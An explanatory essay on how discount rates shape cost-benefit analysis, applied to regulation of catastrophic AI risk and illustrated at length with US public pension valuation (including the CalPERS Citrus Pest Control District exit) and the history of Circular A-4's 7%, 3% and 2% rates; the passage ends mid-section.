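# How discount rates tilt cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk

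## What a discount rate does in cost-benefit analysis

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a rule or project is worth having. Officials list a measure's expected costs and benefits, put a money value on as many as they can, and compare the totals. The costs and benefits seldom fall in the same year. A flood wall, for example, costs money now and keeps water out for decades. To compare a dollar in 2056 with a dollar in 2026, officials use a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year it lies in the future.

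A small annual discount rate compounds into a large discount over decades, so the choice of rate can decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. This matters for any rule meant to lower catastrophic AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, economic collapse or human extinction. Companies pay for safety tests this year, but the disaster those tests might prevent could come soon, in thirty years, or never. An analyst has to express the value of possibly preventing it as a figure that can be compared with the cost of the tests.

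### Counting costs, chances and deaths

Before an agency adopts a rule, it prepares a regulatory impact analysis, which is the official estimate of the rule's costs and benefits. For example, a hypothetical rule on factory boilers would require manufacturers to spend $50 million on better valves, which would prevent $20 million of damage to buildings and, on average, four deaths. The agency would have to judge whether those benefits justify the cost.

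"On average" here means an expected value. Nobody knows which boilers will burst, so the agency multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The same calculation works for rarer and larger events. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a rule that halved the chance would have an expected benefit of $5 billion. The actual loss would be either nothing or $1 trillion, and the expected value leaves out how much people dislike that gamble.

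The four deaths need a money value too. Agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one death avoided. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives a simple example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life in that group. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) likewise describes its figures as what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so the figures don't put a price on any particular person.

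The US Department of Transportation uses a much higher number. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. That is $142 per person to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At this value, the four boiler deaths count for $56.8 million, the rule's benefits come to $76.8 million, and the rule passes.

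The method can also be applied to disasters. At $14.2 million per life, a catastrophe that killed a million Americans would count as a $14.2 trillion loss, before economic damage. But this is an extrapolation, because the value per life describes choices about small risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a tiny risk of death usually does not have $14.2 million to avoid certain death.

### Present value

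So far the boiler rule's benefits have arrived at once. Suppose they arrive in 20 years.

Someone who invests a sum PV at a yearly rate r has PV × (1 + r) after one year. The second year's return applies to that larger amount, which gives PV × (1 + r)², and after t years the investor has PV × (1 + r)^t. To find the sum today that would grow into a benefit B in year t, set the two equal and divide:

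PV = B / (1 + r)^t

PV, or present value, is what a future sum is worth today after discounting. For benefits spread over many years, the analyst discounts each year's benefit separately and adds the results. Analysts usually state costs and benefits in constant prices and use a "real" discount rate, which is net of inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for officials, warns against adding the inflation rate to the discount rate.

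Here is how the formula discounts $1 trillion of harm at three rates that American regulators have used.

| Harm of $1 trillion arrives in | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $906 billion | $863 billion | $713 billion |
| 30 years | $552 billion | $412 billion | $131 billion |
| 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a harm 30 years away by about three quarters. For a harm five years away, the cut is about a fifth, which is less than the error in almost any estimate of what an AI disaster would cost, so the rate matters fairly little to anyone who expects the danger soon. For a harm a century away, the cut is more than 99%, and the result depends almost entirely on the rate.

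The discount rate can also determine whether an ordinary regulation passes a cost-benefit test. If the boiler rule's benefits arrive in 20 years, they are worth $51.7 million today at a 2% rate, just above the rule's $50 million cost. At 3% they are worth $42.5 million, so the rule fails the test.

### Time and risk

A discount rate does two separate jobs, and much of the confusion about it comes from running them together.

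One purpose of a discount rate is to adjust for time. Even a payment that is certain to arrive is worth less if it arrives later. The rate for such a payment is the risk-free rate, the return on an investment treated as certain to pay, such as an inflation-linked government bond. For 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget forecast real interest rates of 1.6% on ten-year US government debt and 2.0% on thirty-year debt. These forecasts come from a memorandum on leasing and similar decisions that excludes regulatory analysis from its scope (OMB 2026), but they show roughly how high a risk-free rate is.

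The discount rate also adjusts for risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the British Treasury commissioned, splits the rate for any project into the risk-free rate and a risk premium. The premium is positive if the project's payoff tends to come in good times and negative if it tends to come in bad times. A payoff that is uncertain but unrelated to the state of the economy, such as one that depends on a coin toss, carries no premium when a whole society shares it, because wins and losses across many such projects roughly cancel.

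Timing matters because an extra thousand dollars means less to people in a boom than in a slump. A toll road collects most of its money in booms, when people need it least, so its future revenue should be discounted at a higher rate. Fire insurance pays out when people need money most, after their house has burned down, so they buy it even though they lose money on average. Such payoffs should be discounted at less than the risk-free rate.

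Beta is the measure of how far a payoff rises and falls with the economy as a whole. In the standard model from finance:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect for holding a broad range of shares instead of safe bonds. A payoff with a beta of 1 rises and falls as much as the market, one with a beta of 0 does not move with it, and one with a negative beta pays most when the market falls. OMB's *Appendix D* (2023) applied the model to federal investments. It multiplied a 2.5% market premium by a beta of 0.45 to get about 1.1%, then added a 2.0% risk-free rate to reach 3.1%.

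Unlike fire insurance, some protection against disaster is worth most in good times. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023), the guidance that the appendix belonged to, gives the example of a project that shields property from natural hazards. The property is worth more when the economy has grown, so protecting it brings larger benefits then, and the project's beta is positive. Spending to prepare for a pandemic might instead bring its largest benefits when people are already badly off, and OMB accepted that this could justify a negative premium. An AI safety rule could have a positive or negative beta, depending on whether the harm it prevents grows with prosperity or ends it.

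### Adjusting the benefit instead of the rate

An analyst can also keep the rate unchanged and adjust the benefit for risk before discounting it. To do this, the analyst replaces the uncertain benefit with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that someone would accept in place of the gamble. In OMB's example, a person values a 50-50 chance of $100 or nothing at $45, rather than at its expected value of $50, because of the risk.

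If that gamble pays out in 30 years and the risk-free rate is 2%, discounting the $45 at 2% gives $24.84. Discounting the full $50 at about 2.36% gives the same result. Either method is fine, but an analyst who discounts the $45 at 2.36% gets $22.36 and counts the same risk twice. OMB's guidance therefore allowed 2.0% where benefits were already certainty equivalents and 3.1% where they were not, and an agency might need both rates within a single analysis.

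OMB preferred to adjust the benefit for risk rather than add a premium to the discount rate. This makes sense because a premium compounds over time, whether or not the risk grows that way. Raising the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% cuts the present value of a benefit by about 28% if it is 30 years away and about 66% if it is a century away.

Analysts can easily count the same uncertainty twice when they assess catastrophes. The expected value should account for the chance that the disaster never happens. If an agency multiplies a trillion-dollar loss by a 1% probability, and then picks a high discount rate because the risk seems speculative, it has reduced the estimated benefit of prevention twice for the same uncertainty.

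Risk aversion makes an uncertain gain worth less than its average, but as OMB noted, it can make an uncertain cost weigh more than its average. A higher discount rate shrinks both, so an analyst who raises the rate on a future loss because it is risky will usually move the estimate in the wrong direction. The exception is a loss that is largest when people are rich.

### Two ways of choosing a rate

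Where does the number come from? Economists have two main answers.

A social time preference rate starts from how society values present against future consumption. *Accounting for Systematic Risk in Benefit-Cost Analysis* traces modern thinking on the subject to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a nation should save, and the usual formula carries his name. The Ramsey rule is:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit merely because it comes later. HM Treasury sets it at 0.5%, within a plausible range of 0 to 1%. It is the term most disputed on moral grounds. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics found it indefensible to apply δ to decisions that irreversibly take wealth from future people.

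The second term reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer and so get less out of an extra pound. Consumption per person grows at g, which HM Treasury puts at 2.0% a year, and μ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1.0, the Treasury's figure, someone with twice the consumption gets half as much from an extra pound; at 1.5, the top of the estimates the Treasury cites, they get about a third as much. Multiplying μ by g gives 2.0%, and adding δ gives 2.5%. The Treasury then adds another 1.0% for catastrophic and systemic risk. Freeman and Groom prefer a μ of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, which gives 2.375% before any such addition.

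The rule can give a negative discount rate. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the Treasury's values for δ and μ would give a rate of 0.5% − 1.0% = −0.5%, and a pound later would count for more than a pound now.

A social opportunity cost rate starts from the return that money could earn elsewhere in the economy. If a rule diverts money from businesses that would have earned 7% on it, and the rule returns only 3%, society has given up the better investment. This is a serious argument, but it has two weak points. First, some of the money would have been spent on consumption rather than invested. OMB preferred to handle this by counting each dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar of lost consumption before discounting, which adjusts the cost rather than the discount rate. Second, a 7% business return is partly compensation for the risk of losing the money, so a discount rate based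 on average returns includes that compensation too.

The two methods give almost the same risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom get 1.875% from time preference, after an allowance for rare disasters, and about 2% from British government bonds. For the risk premium on an average public project, they get 0.5% from the first method and 1.9% from the second. Most of the remaining disagreement between the methods is about risk.

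### Catastrophes that people survive, and extinction

A catastrophe might kill millions and wreck the economy but leave most people alive. The survivors would be poorer, so an extra dollar would mean more to them, and the fire insurance argument would apply to any measure that had reduced the damage. Freeman and Groom add that the prospect of such disasters also lowers the risk-free rate, because a society that may be poorer later has more reason to save now.

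This reasoning fails for extinction, which would leave nobody whose extra dollar an economist could value. The chance each year that no one will be around to enjoy a benefit is instead a reason to use a higher discount rate. The British Treasury's extra 1.0% is partly an allowance for this chance, though Freeman and Groom think it overstates the risk of total collapse. The allowance has a perverse effect on the analysis of a rule meant to prevent extinction, because the rule's later benefits count for less when the danger is greater.

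Valuing deaths with the value of a statistical life does not fix the calculation. Eight billion deaths at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. This sum leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and whether to count them is an ethical question that we cannot settle by choosing r.

Present values may not even apply to catastrophic AI risk. The formula requires a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it treats a project ten times as large as worth ten times as much. Those assumptions are reasonable for an investment like a boiler. Freeman and Groom name catastrophic AI among the cases where the probabilities may be unknowable, and they write that in such cases "discounting is toothless." They also think people are too quick to call probabilities unknowable when they are only hard to estimate.

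Where an estimate is possible, the analyst still has to choose a discount rate. Public pension funds face the same choice when they value what they owe retired workers. Some use the return they hope to earn on their investments, and others use the rate on safe bonds. A company that pays for AI safety tests could have invested the money in shares, whose expected return includes compensation for market risk. But the people the tests protect risk losing their livelihoods or their lives, so the analyst has to decide whose risk the discount rate should reflect.

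## Public pensions valued at expected returns or at risk-free rates

American states and cities promise many of their workers a pension for life. They pay into a fund during each worker's career, and the fund invests the money to pay the pension decades later. To calculate what these promises are worth today, a government needs a discount rate. The comparison with safety rules is limited, because a pension is a contract and a safety rule is not. But economists and actuaries have argued over pension discount rates for more than twenty years, and their debate is a good record of what a discount rate can hide.

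A city might promise a retired clerk $100 in 20 years. That promise has a present value of about $26 at a discount rate of 7% and about $55 at 3%, although the payment itself is the same. If the city has $26 in its pension fund, it can call the plan fully funded at 7%, but at 3% it has less than half of what it needs.

Pension rates are nominal, meaning they include inflation, so a 7% pension rate is less extreme than the 7% real rate that American regulators have used. In 2012 the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest American public pension fund, assumed a return of 7.5% and inflation of 2.75%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *CalPERS lowers return expectations, hiking pension costs*. That left a real return of about 4.6%.

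### How the accounting rules set the rate

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) writes the accounting rules for American states and cities. Under Statement No. 68, which GASB (2020) summarises, a government projects the pensions it will have to pay, including automatic cost-of-living increases, and the assets its fund will hold each year. As long as the projected assets cover the payments, the government discounts those payments at the long-term return it expects on the fund's investments. If the projected assets run out, it discounts the remaining payments at the yield on high-quality municipal bonds. It then works out the single rate that gives the same total present value.

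Suppose a plan owes $100 in 10 years, which its projected assets cover, and $100 in 30 years, which they don't. With an expected return of 7% and a municipal bond yield of 4%, the first payment is valued at $51 and the second at $31, for a total of $82. A single rate of about 5.2% gives the same total, so that is the plan's discount rate. If projected assets had covered both payments, the government would have discounted both at 7% and reported $64. An optimistic forecast of returns therefore raises the first rate and also delays the switch to the second, because the assets are projected to last longer.

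IPPFA (2012), an association of Illinois public pension funds, told its members that the new standards use the return on the assets because investment earnings reduce the amount an employer will have to contribute. Earnings do reduce future contributions, but the dispute is over whether that also justifies using the return to measure the size of the debt.

The expected return is typically about the middle of a range that a consultant has modelled, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A fund with assets exactly equal to its reported liability therefore has roughly even odds of needing more money.

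American companies, by contrast, must discount their pension promises at the yield on high-quality corporate bonds. This gives a value close to what an insurer would charge to take the promises over. Canadian and European funds, public and private, also have to use rates from high-quality debt. An American city and a private American company could owe their bus drivers identical pensions but report different liabilities.

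### The case for a risk-free rate

Financial economists start by asking what it would cost the city to settle its promise today. If safe bonds yield 3%, the city can buy a bond for about $55 that will pay $100 in 20 years, and give it to the clerk to settle the debt. The bond and the promise pay the same amount on the same day with the same certainty, so they must have the same value.

Now suppose the city keeps the $55 and buys shares with it. The clerk still gets $100 however the shares perform, and taxpayers have to make up any shortfall. The promise is still worth $55, as it would be if the city had no fund, because the value of a debt depends on how likely the debtor is to pay. A homeowner can't shrink her mortgage by moving her savings from a bank account into the stock market, even if she expects to be richer when the mortgage falls due.

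The expected-return method puts the cost at $26 because $26 will grow to $100 if the fund earns 7% a year. If the fund earns 4%, the $26 grows to only about $57 and taxpayers owe the other $43. Taxpayers are therefore guaranteeing the payment, and in this example the guarantee is worth just under $30, the difference between the two valuations.

The Cato article makes the same argument with a Treasury bond that costs $2,000 and pays $5,000 in 20 years. A government that promises a worker $5,000 in 20 years can report the cost as $1,292 by discounting at 7%. The $708 difference from the bond's price is the value of the risk left to future taxpayers. The article argues that if $1,292 of shares were really as good as $2,000 of bonds, the government could borrow as much as possible, invest it all, and pay for everything else, not just pensions, with the profit.

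Shares return more than bonds on average, but the extra return is a premium for bearing risk. A pension fund invested heavily in shares will probably fall short after a crash, when taxpayers have also lost income and savings. Counting the premium in advance as a reduction in the pension debt ignores that risk.

Robert Novy-Marx and Joshua Rauh examined 116 state pension plans in *Public Pension Promises* (2011) to see how much the choice of discount rate matters nationally. The plans published their total liabilities but not the yearly payments behind them, so Novy-Marx and Rauh reconstructed the payments by modelling each plan's members and their benefits. They made sure that the payments, discounted at the plan's own rate, matched its reported liability. Then they discounted the same payments at other rates.

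"Public Pension Promises: How Big Are They and What Are They Worth?" (Novy-Marx and Rauh, 2011) estimates that the pension benefits state workers had already earned at their current salaries were worth $3.20 trillion as of June 2009, if states were as likely to default on pensions as on their bonds. Discounted at Treasury yields, which assume no default, the same promised payments were worth $4.43 trillion, or 38% more.

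According to the Cato article, Rauh and Oliver Giesecke later estimated that state and local plans had a combined shortfall of about $6.5 trillion in 2021, while the usual reported figure was between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The $6.5 trillion is net of assets and includes local plans, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2009 numbers. Interest rates were also very low in 2021. By October 2023 a suitable bond rate had risen to around 5%, compared with an expected return of around 7%, and the true shortfall had presumably narrowed. By the article's estimate, each percentage point cut from the rate adds 10% to 20% to a plan's liability, so a two-point gap would still raise the liability by roughly 20% to 45%.

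### The case for the expected return

A city treasurer usually needs a pension valuation to decide how much to put into the fund next year, not to sell the city's pension promises. The return on the fund's investments matters for that decision, which defenders of current practice think is the main purpose of the valuation. During a 2016 argument over CalPERS, the think tank CEPR argued that if the forecasts are sound, governments should care most about the figure based on expected returns. Its response is collected in STUMP's *Calpers Reactions* (2016), a post on a pensions blog.

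Suppose the city accepted the economists' figure, set aside $55 for the clerk, and invested it in a portfolio that actually earned 7% a year. After 20 years it would have $214 to make a $100 payment, which leaves the question of who gets the other $114.

Alicia Munnell, then director of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, argues in *Appropriate Discount Rate for Public Plans Is Not Simple* (2016) that a plan will build up an ever-larger surplus if it sets contributions using a riskless rate but invests partly in shares. She expects politicians to then raise benefits or cut contributions for later taxpayers, who would gain at earlier taxpayers' expense. She concludes that setting contributions by the expected return is "probably the least bad option."

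Overfunding is a real danger. Many plans appeared overfunded in the 1990s and raised benefits, and CalPERS also cut the contributions it asked for, but those plans were using expected returns. Munnell uses the same episode to argue for a riskless rate in financial reports, because lower reported funding would have eliminated the surpluses and discouraged the benefit increases.

Sponsors also point out that a state will probably still exist in fifty years, so it can wait for markets to recover and raise contributions gradually if they don't. A company can go bankrupt, which gives its workers good reason to ask what it would cost to settle their pensions today. *Public Pension Accounting Rules and Economic Outcomes* (Naughton, Petacchi and Weber, 2015) describes the accounting rules for companies as designed to estimate that settlement cost, and the rules for governments as designed to help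 set a reasonable schedule of contributions.

Governments last long enough to spread the losses from a crash over several generations, which no individual saver can do. This is a reason for public funds to own some shares, but a weaker reason to discount pensions at expected returns, because spreading a loss doesn't avoid it and waiting can make a shortfall worse. A fund that earns 6% a year instead of the expected 7% is about 5% short after five years and 17% short after twenty.

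A more practical objection is that liabilities valued with bond yields change every day, and a school district can't plan its staffing around the bond market. In the year to June 2024, changes in assumptions, mainly a rise in Treasury yields, cut the liabilities of one small CalPERS pool by about 7%. The Cato article replies that a plan can avoid this volatility by buying bonds that rise and fall with its liabilities, but it then gives up the higher expected return and needs larger contributions. Calpensions' *UC paper argues full pension funding not needed* (2017) quotes California's governor, Jerry Brown, on the costs that a lower forecast imposes on state and local government. The University of California paper in the headline went further and disputed that public plans need full funding at all.

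Some defenders of discounting at expected returns reject the premise that public pensions are safe. *New York Times Owes CalPERS a Retraction for Hatchet Job* (2016), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, argues that pension benefits should not be discounted as if the US Treasury had promised them. California's credit rating was AA−, well short of certainty, and the state had issued IOUs in 2009 to get through a budget crisis. Voters can amend the constitutional clause that protects pensions. When an employer defaults on what it owes CalPERS, CalPERS can reduce the benefits of that employer's workers.

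### How much to save, and what the promise is worth

In *Discounting Pension Liabilities*, Jeffrey Brown and George Pennacchi answer this objection by separating two purposes of a pension valuation. They argue that a valuation meant to show whether a plan has enough money should use a default-free rate, even when the pensions might go unpaid. One meant to find the market value of the benefits should use a rate that includes the risk of default.

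If the city's finances were so bad that investors demanded 6% to lend to it, the market value of the clerk's claim to $100 would be only about $31, because she might never see the money. But the city would still have to set aside $55 in safe bonds to be sure of paying her.

If the city used $31 as its measure of funding, its plan would look healthier as the city got closer to bankruptcy. At a 10% discount rate, the liability would fall to $15, and a city that nobody trusted could report a surplus. A default-free rate avoids this problem. In a passage reproduced in niepelt.ch's *Discounting Pension Liabilities*, Brown and Pennacchi explain that this rate shows members how much money would assure payment of their promised benefits.

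Naked Capitalism's objection is therefore a good argument about market value, but a poor one about funding. It also doesn't justify a 7% discount rate, because the risk that a city will default on its pensions has little to do with the return its fund expects from shares. A city can change its portfolio without changing its credit risk.

Governments must also set contributions, and Munnell's worry about surpluses still applies there. A government could report a liability of $55, contribute on a schedule that assumes some investment gains, and tell taxpayers how much they might have to add later. Munnell favours roughly this arrangement, though in 2016 she thought the average assumed return of 7.6% was too high and that plans should move to 6%.

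### Citrus Pest Control District No. 2

The pension plan of Citrus Pest Control District No. 2 shows what happens when a plan moves from one method to the other. The district is a tiny public agency that fights insects and plant diseases in the orchards of Riverside County, California. CalPERS ran its plan, which covered one employee and five retirees by the time the district left CalPERS. The plan had looked well funded for years. CalPERS's *List of Super Funded Plans for Fiscal Year 2009-2010* includes it, and a CalPERS report of October 2014 showed it more than 40% overfunded at an assumed return of about 7.5%.

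In 2015 the district decided to leave CalPERS and switch to individual retirement accounts. CalPERS then revalued the pensions at 2.56% and found a shortfall of $447,000, according to the *New York Times* story quoted in Managerial Econ's *Public pensions keep two sets of books* (2016). The bill came to more than half a million dollars. Larry Houser, the district's general manager, told the newspaper that his board "was somewhat shocked," according to an extract carried by the Center for Jobs.

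The change in rate alone could produce a reversal this large. A payment due in ten years is worth 60% more at 2.56% than at 7.5%, so if the retirees' payments were about ten years away on average, a plan with a 40% surplus would instead have a shortfall of about an eighth.

CalPERS used two rates because it has few ways to make up investment losses once an employer leaves. It moves the employer's assets and pension promises into a separate pool, and the employer generally pays nothing more, apart from any fixed instalments agreed when it left. In *Changes to the Terminated Agency Pool* (2011), CalPERS told employers that it would therefore invest the pool's money to match the pensions it had to pay, and value those pensions at Treasury yields, then 3.8%. The change raised the pool's liabilities from $60 million to nearly $92 million. CalPERS's *Method to Determine the Discount Rate, Inflation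 Assumption and Wage Growth Assumption* sets out the formula, a mix of 10-year and 30-year Treasury yields weighted to match the timing of the payments.

The *Times* accused CalPERS of keeping two sets of books and wrongly claimed that it hid the worse one. CalPERS had been giving employers estimates of their exit bills, and the district's October 2014 report contained one. The district's manager replied in a comment on the Naked Capitalism post that the report was out of date and that he had budgeted $90,000 based on a preliminary CalPERS estimate. Falling yields may explain part of the difference, since the report quoted a 30-year Treasury rate of 3.55% for June 2014, a full percentage point above the rate CalPERS finally used.

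Naked Capitalism and Munnell thought that a strict valuation for departing employers was little guide to valuing a continuing plan. STUMP accepted the exit bill and asked why the ordinary valuation was so far below it. Almost everyone in the district's plan had already retired. Their benefits were known, and they would receive the same money whether the district stayed or left. The one big difference was that if the district stayed, CalPERS could require more money from it later.

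That right to ask for more money is valuable to CalPERS. The columnist Megan McArdle, whom STUMP quotes, compared it to an off-balance-sheet asset, namely taxpayers' money. This seems to me the most useful way to read the case, because the district had been obliged to cover bad investment results all along but only saw the price of that obligation when it tried to leave.

CalPERS's *Terminated Agency Risk Pool Actuarial Valuation as of June 30, 2024* puts the exit pool's assets at $367 million and its liabilities at $159 million. The pool already had 240% of what it needed in 2009, before CalPERS adopted the stricter rate, so the surplus doesn't necessarily mean that CalPERS overcharges employers who leave.

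### What funds do when a higher rate pays

Pension trustees have a reason to buy riskier assets if doing so lets their fund justify a higher expected return and therefore report less debt. Andonov, Bauer and Cremers (2016), in *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates*, tested whether trustees respond this way by comparing American public funds with American corporate funds and with public and private funds in Canada and Europe. Only the American public funds could raise their discount rates by changing their investments.

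A fund with more retired members would normally be expected to take less risk, because it has to pay out sooner. Among the funds in the comparison group, a 10% increase in the share of retired members went with a 1.7% lower allocation to risky assets (shares, high-yield bonds and alternative assets such as private equity). In American public funds, the same increase went with a 5.9% higher allocation to these assets and a discount rate 0.75 percentage points higher.

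Interest rates provided a second test. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from 7% in 1994 to below 2% in 2012, which should have lowered expected returns and discount rates. Andonov and colleagues associate that fall with American public funds increasing the share of their money in risky assets by about 15 percentage points, a shift the other funds did not make.

The extra risk did not bring better investment results. American public funds trailed their benchmarks by about half a percentage point a year, and funds with more retirees did worse. A fund whose trustees were all state politicians or officials held 10 percentage points more of its portfolio in risky assets than a fund with no such trustees.

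The comparison with other funds makes this evidence fairly strong. Public funds in Canada and Europe didn't behave this way, so public ownership alone is a poor explanation. Corporate funds in the United States didn't either, so American markets probably aren't the cause. Andonov and colleagues still could not rule out that weaker skills or political pressure caused the poor returns. Their data also end before GASB introduced the blended rate, although a plan can still use its expected return throughout if its assets are projected not to run out.

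Naughton and colleagues studied 984 yearly observations of state pensions from 1990 to 2009. States overestimated their pension returns by more when they ran deficits, when the governor faced a close election, and when they issued debt. States that overestimated more were also less likely to raise taxes or cut spending in the middle of a bad year.

Governments can be tempted to raise the discount rate because doing so lowers their pension contributions. In 2008 CalPERS's main fund used a rate of 7.75%. Raising it by a quarter of a percentage point would have cut California's annual contribution by about $790 million, more than the state's $412 million deficit that year. In 1989 New York's largest fund raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75%, which cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped to close a budget gap.

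The discount rate may also affect hiring. Naughton and colleagues found that states with larger unreported pension gaps spent more on payroll one, three and five years later. Most of this association came from the discount rate built into the GASB rules, and little from states' own optimism about returns. One explanation is that officials can recognize an inflated forecast but trust the standard method, and so underestimate what each new employee costs.

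Lowering the discount rate has immediate costs, and boards resist it. In 2012 CalPERS's chief actuary recommended a cut from 7.75% to 7.25%. The board cut the rate only to 7.5%, which still added $167 million to the state's pension costs in the next budget. But when plans lowered their rates after GASB's 2012 reform, states and cities contributed more, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Bad Accounting Can't Make Public Pension Funding Shortfall Crisis Add Up*.

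### The low-risk figure that actuaries now disclose

Since 2023, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 4 (ASOP 4) has required American actuaries to include a second figure in pension funding reports, the "low-default-risk obligation measure". It values the benefits earned so far at a rate taken from high-quality bonds. The actuary must also explain what the figure means for the plan's funding, its contributions and the security of its benefits.

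The gap between the two numbers depends on bond yields and has narrowed. CalPERS's rates for continuing and departing employers show roughly how much. The 2011 rates come from Calpensions' *CalPERS boosts cost of terminating pension plans* (2011).

| $100 due in 20 years | Continuing employer | Departing employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $22 (at 7.75%) | $47 (at 3.8%) |
| Citrus district's exit | $24 (at 7.5%) | $60 (at 2.56%) |
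| June 2024 | $27 (at 6.8%) | $43 (at 4.34%) |

Groups that represent public pension plans have published suggested wording for the new disclosure. It presents the difference between the low-risk figure and the ordinary liability as the savings taxpayers can expect from a diversified portfolio. The Cato article calls the same difference a hidden cost. The groups are right that a diversified portfolio will probably cost taxpayers less on average, but they leave out what taxpayers would have to pay if it doesn't. A reader who sees only the word "savings" could easily miss that risk.

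The disclosure has had limited practical effect. The standard doesn't require a government to contribute more or to put the low-risk figure in its financial statements, and actuaries don't have to show what one more year of work adds to the low-risk liability. The discount rate still depends on the portfolio. In CalPERS's *Agenda Item 5a* (2025), staff recommended keeping the rate at 6.8% if the board adopted a reference portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds.

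Most of Britain's large public pension schemes, such as those for teachers and hospital staff, have no investments, so there is no expected return to use as a discount rate. The government pays these pensions out of current revenue. To set employers' contributions, the Treasury uses the SCAPE rate, which follows the expected long-run growth of GDP, on the reasoning that a larger economy will yield more tax to pay the pensions. In 2023 it cut the rate from 2.4% to 1.7% above consumer price inflation, which raised the contributions required from schools and hospitals even though the pensions stayed the same.

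## United States regulation, from 7 and 3 percent to 2 percent and back

For most of the past two decades, US federal agencies have had to discount a rule's benefits twice, once at 7%, an estimate of what private capital earns, and once at 3%. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration brought them back in 2025.

The discount rates are in Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, enforces it. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to send OIRA their significant rules before publishing them, with a full analysis of costs and benefits for the largest. OIRA can ask for changes or send a rule back.

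### Where 7% and 3% came from

OMB's first guidelines recommended a discount rate of 10%, which OMB cut to 7% in 1992 (Cordes (2026), *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The 2003 circular kept 7% as an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, including real estate and small businesses as well as corporations. This is a social opportunity cost rate, which suits a rule that displaces investment.

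But if a rule raises consumer prices instead, people mostly give up consumption. For that case OMB added a 3% rate, meant to measure time preference. It based the figure on ten-year Treasury bonds, whose real return had averaged about 3.1% over the previous thirty years.

Agencies have to report results at both rates, and the circular has no formula for choosing between them. A rule that costs $100 million now and prevents $300 million of harm in 30 years has benefits worth $124 million at 3%, which is more than its cost, but only $39 million at 7%.

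For rules with important effects on later generations, an agency may add a third calculation at a lower, positive rate alongside the other two. OMB cited estimates of 1% to 3% for such cases. Its reasons were that people alive today are deciding for people who have no say, and that nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century.

Under the 2003 circular, if a regulation's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency should also estimate the probabilities of different outcomes rather than give only its best guess. If it can't value an important benefit, it can work out how large the benefit would need to be to justify the cost. For example, an AI rule that costs $1 billion a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. By default, though, agencies treat society as indifferent to risk and count only the expected loss.

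### How OMB reached 2%

The 3% rate was based on the real return on government debt, and by 2023 it was out of date. A common measure of that return had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003, according to OIRA's press release for the new circular, *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*.

For its April 2023 draft, OMB repeated the old calculation with newer data, averaging the real yield on ten-year Treasury debt from 1993 to 2022. For years before 2003, it subtracted consumer price inflation from the nominal yield, and from 2003 on it used the yield on inflation-protected bonds. The average was 1.7%.

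The final version, in November, raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points to 2% because OMB switched from the consumer price index (CPI) to the personal consumption expenditures index (PCE) to measure inflation (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB decided that PCE better reflects how people switch to other goods when prices change. CPI inflation runs about 0.3 points higher, so real yields are lower when measured with CPI. If a bond pays 4% while CPI inflation is 2.3% and PCE inflation is 2.0%, its real yield is 1.7% using CPI and 2.0% using PCE. OMB planned to update the rate every three years.

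Nine outside experts reviewed the draft, and several complained that 1.7% was falsely precise. One of them, Blomquist (2024), later collected the comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* and read them as a near-consensus for a central rate of about 3%. That seems to overstate the support for 3%. Three reviewers, including Cordes, recommended it as the central rate. Kenneth Gillingham recommended 2%, and Christina Romer recommended a range of 2% to 3%. Viscusi (2024) recommended 2%, with 3% as a second rate, in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*. The reviewers agreed more clearly that agencies should show results at several rates.

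Cordes and Viscusi also suspected that the Federal Reserve had held bond yields down for years, making the thirty-year average too low a guide to future rates. The American Action Forum warned in its *Comments on the Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) that inflation and interest rates had already risen well above the levels in that average. These worries were reasonable in 2023, but OMB's forecasts of real rates for 2026 are still no higher than 2%, so the evidence since then favours a rate near 2%.

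### Lost investment

According to OIRA's press release, people had defended the 7% rate on two grounds, lost investment and risk. In 2023, OMB decided to deal with each separately.

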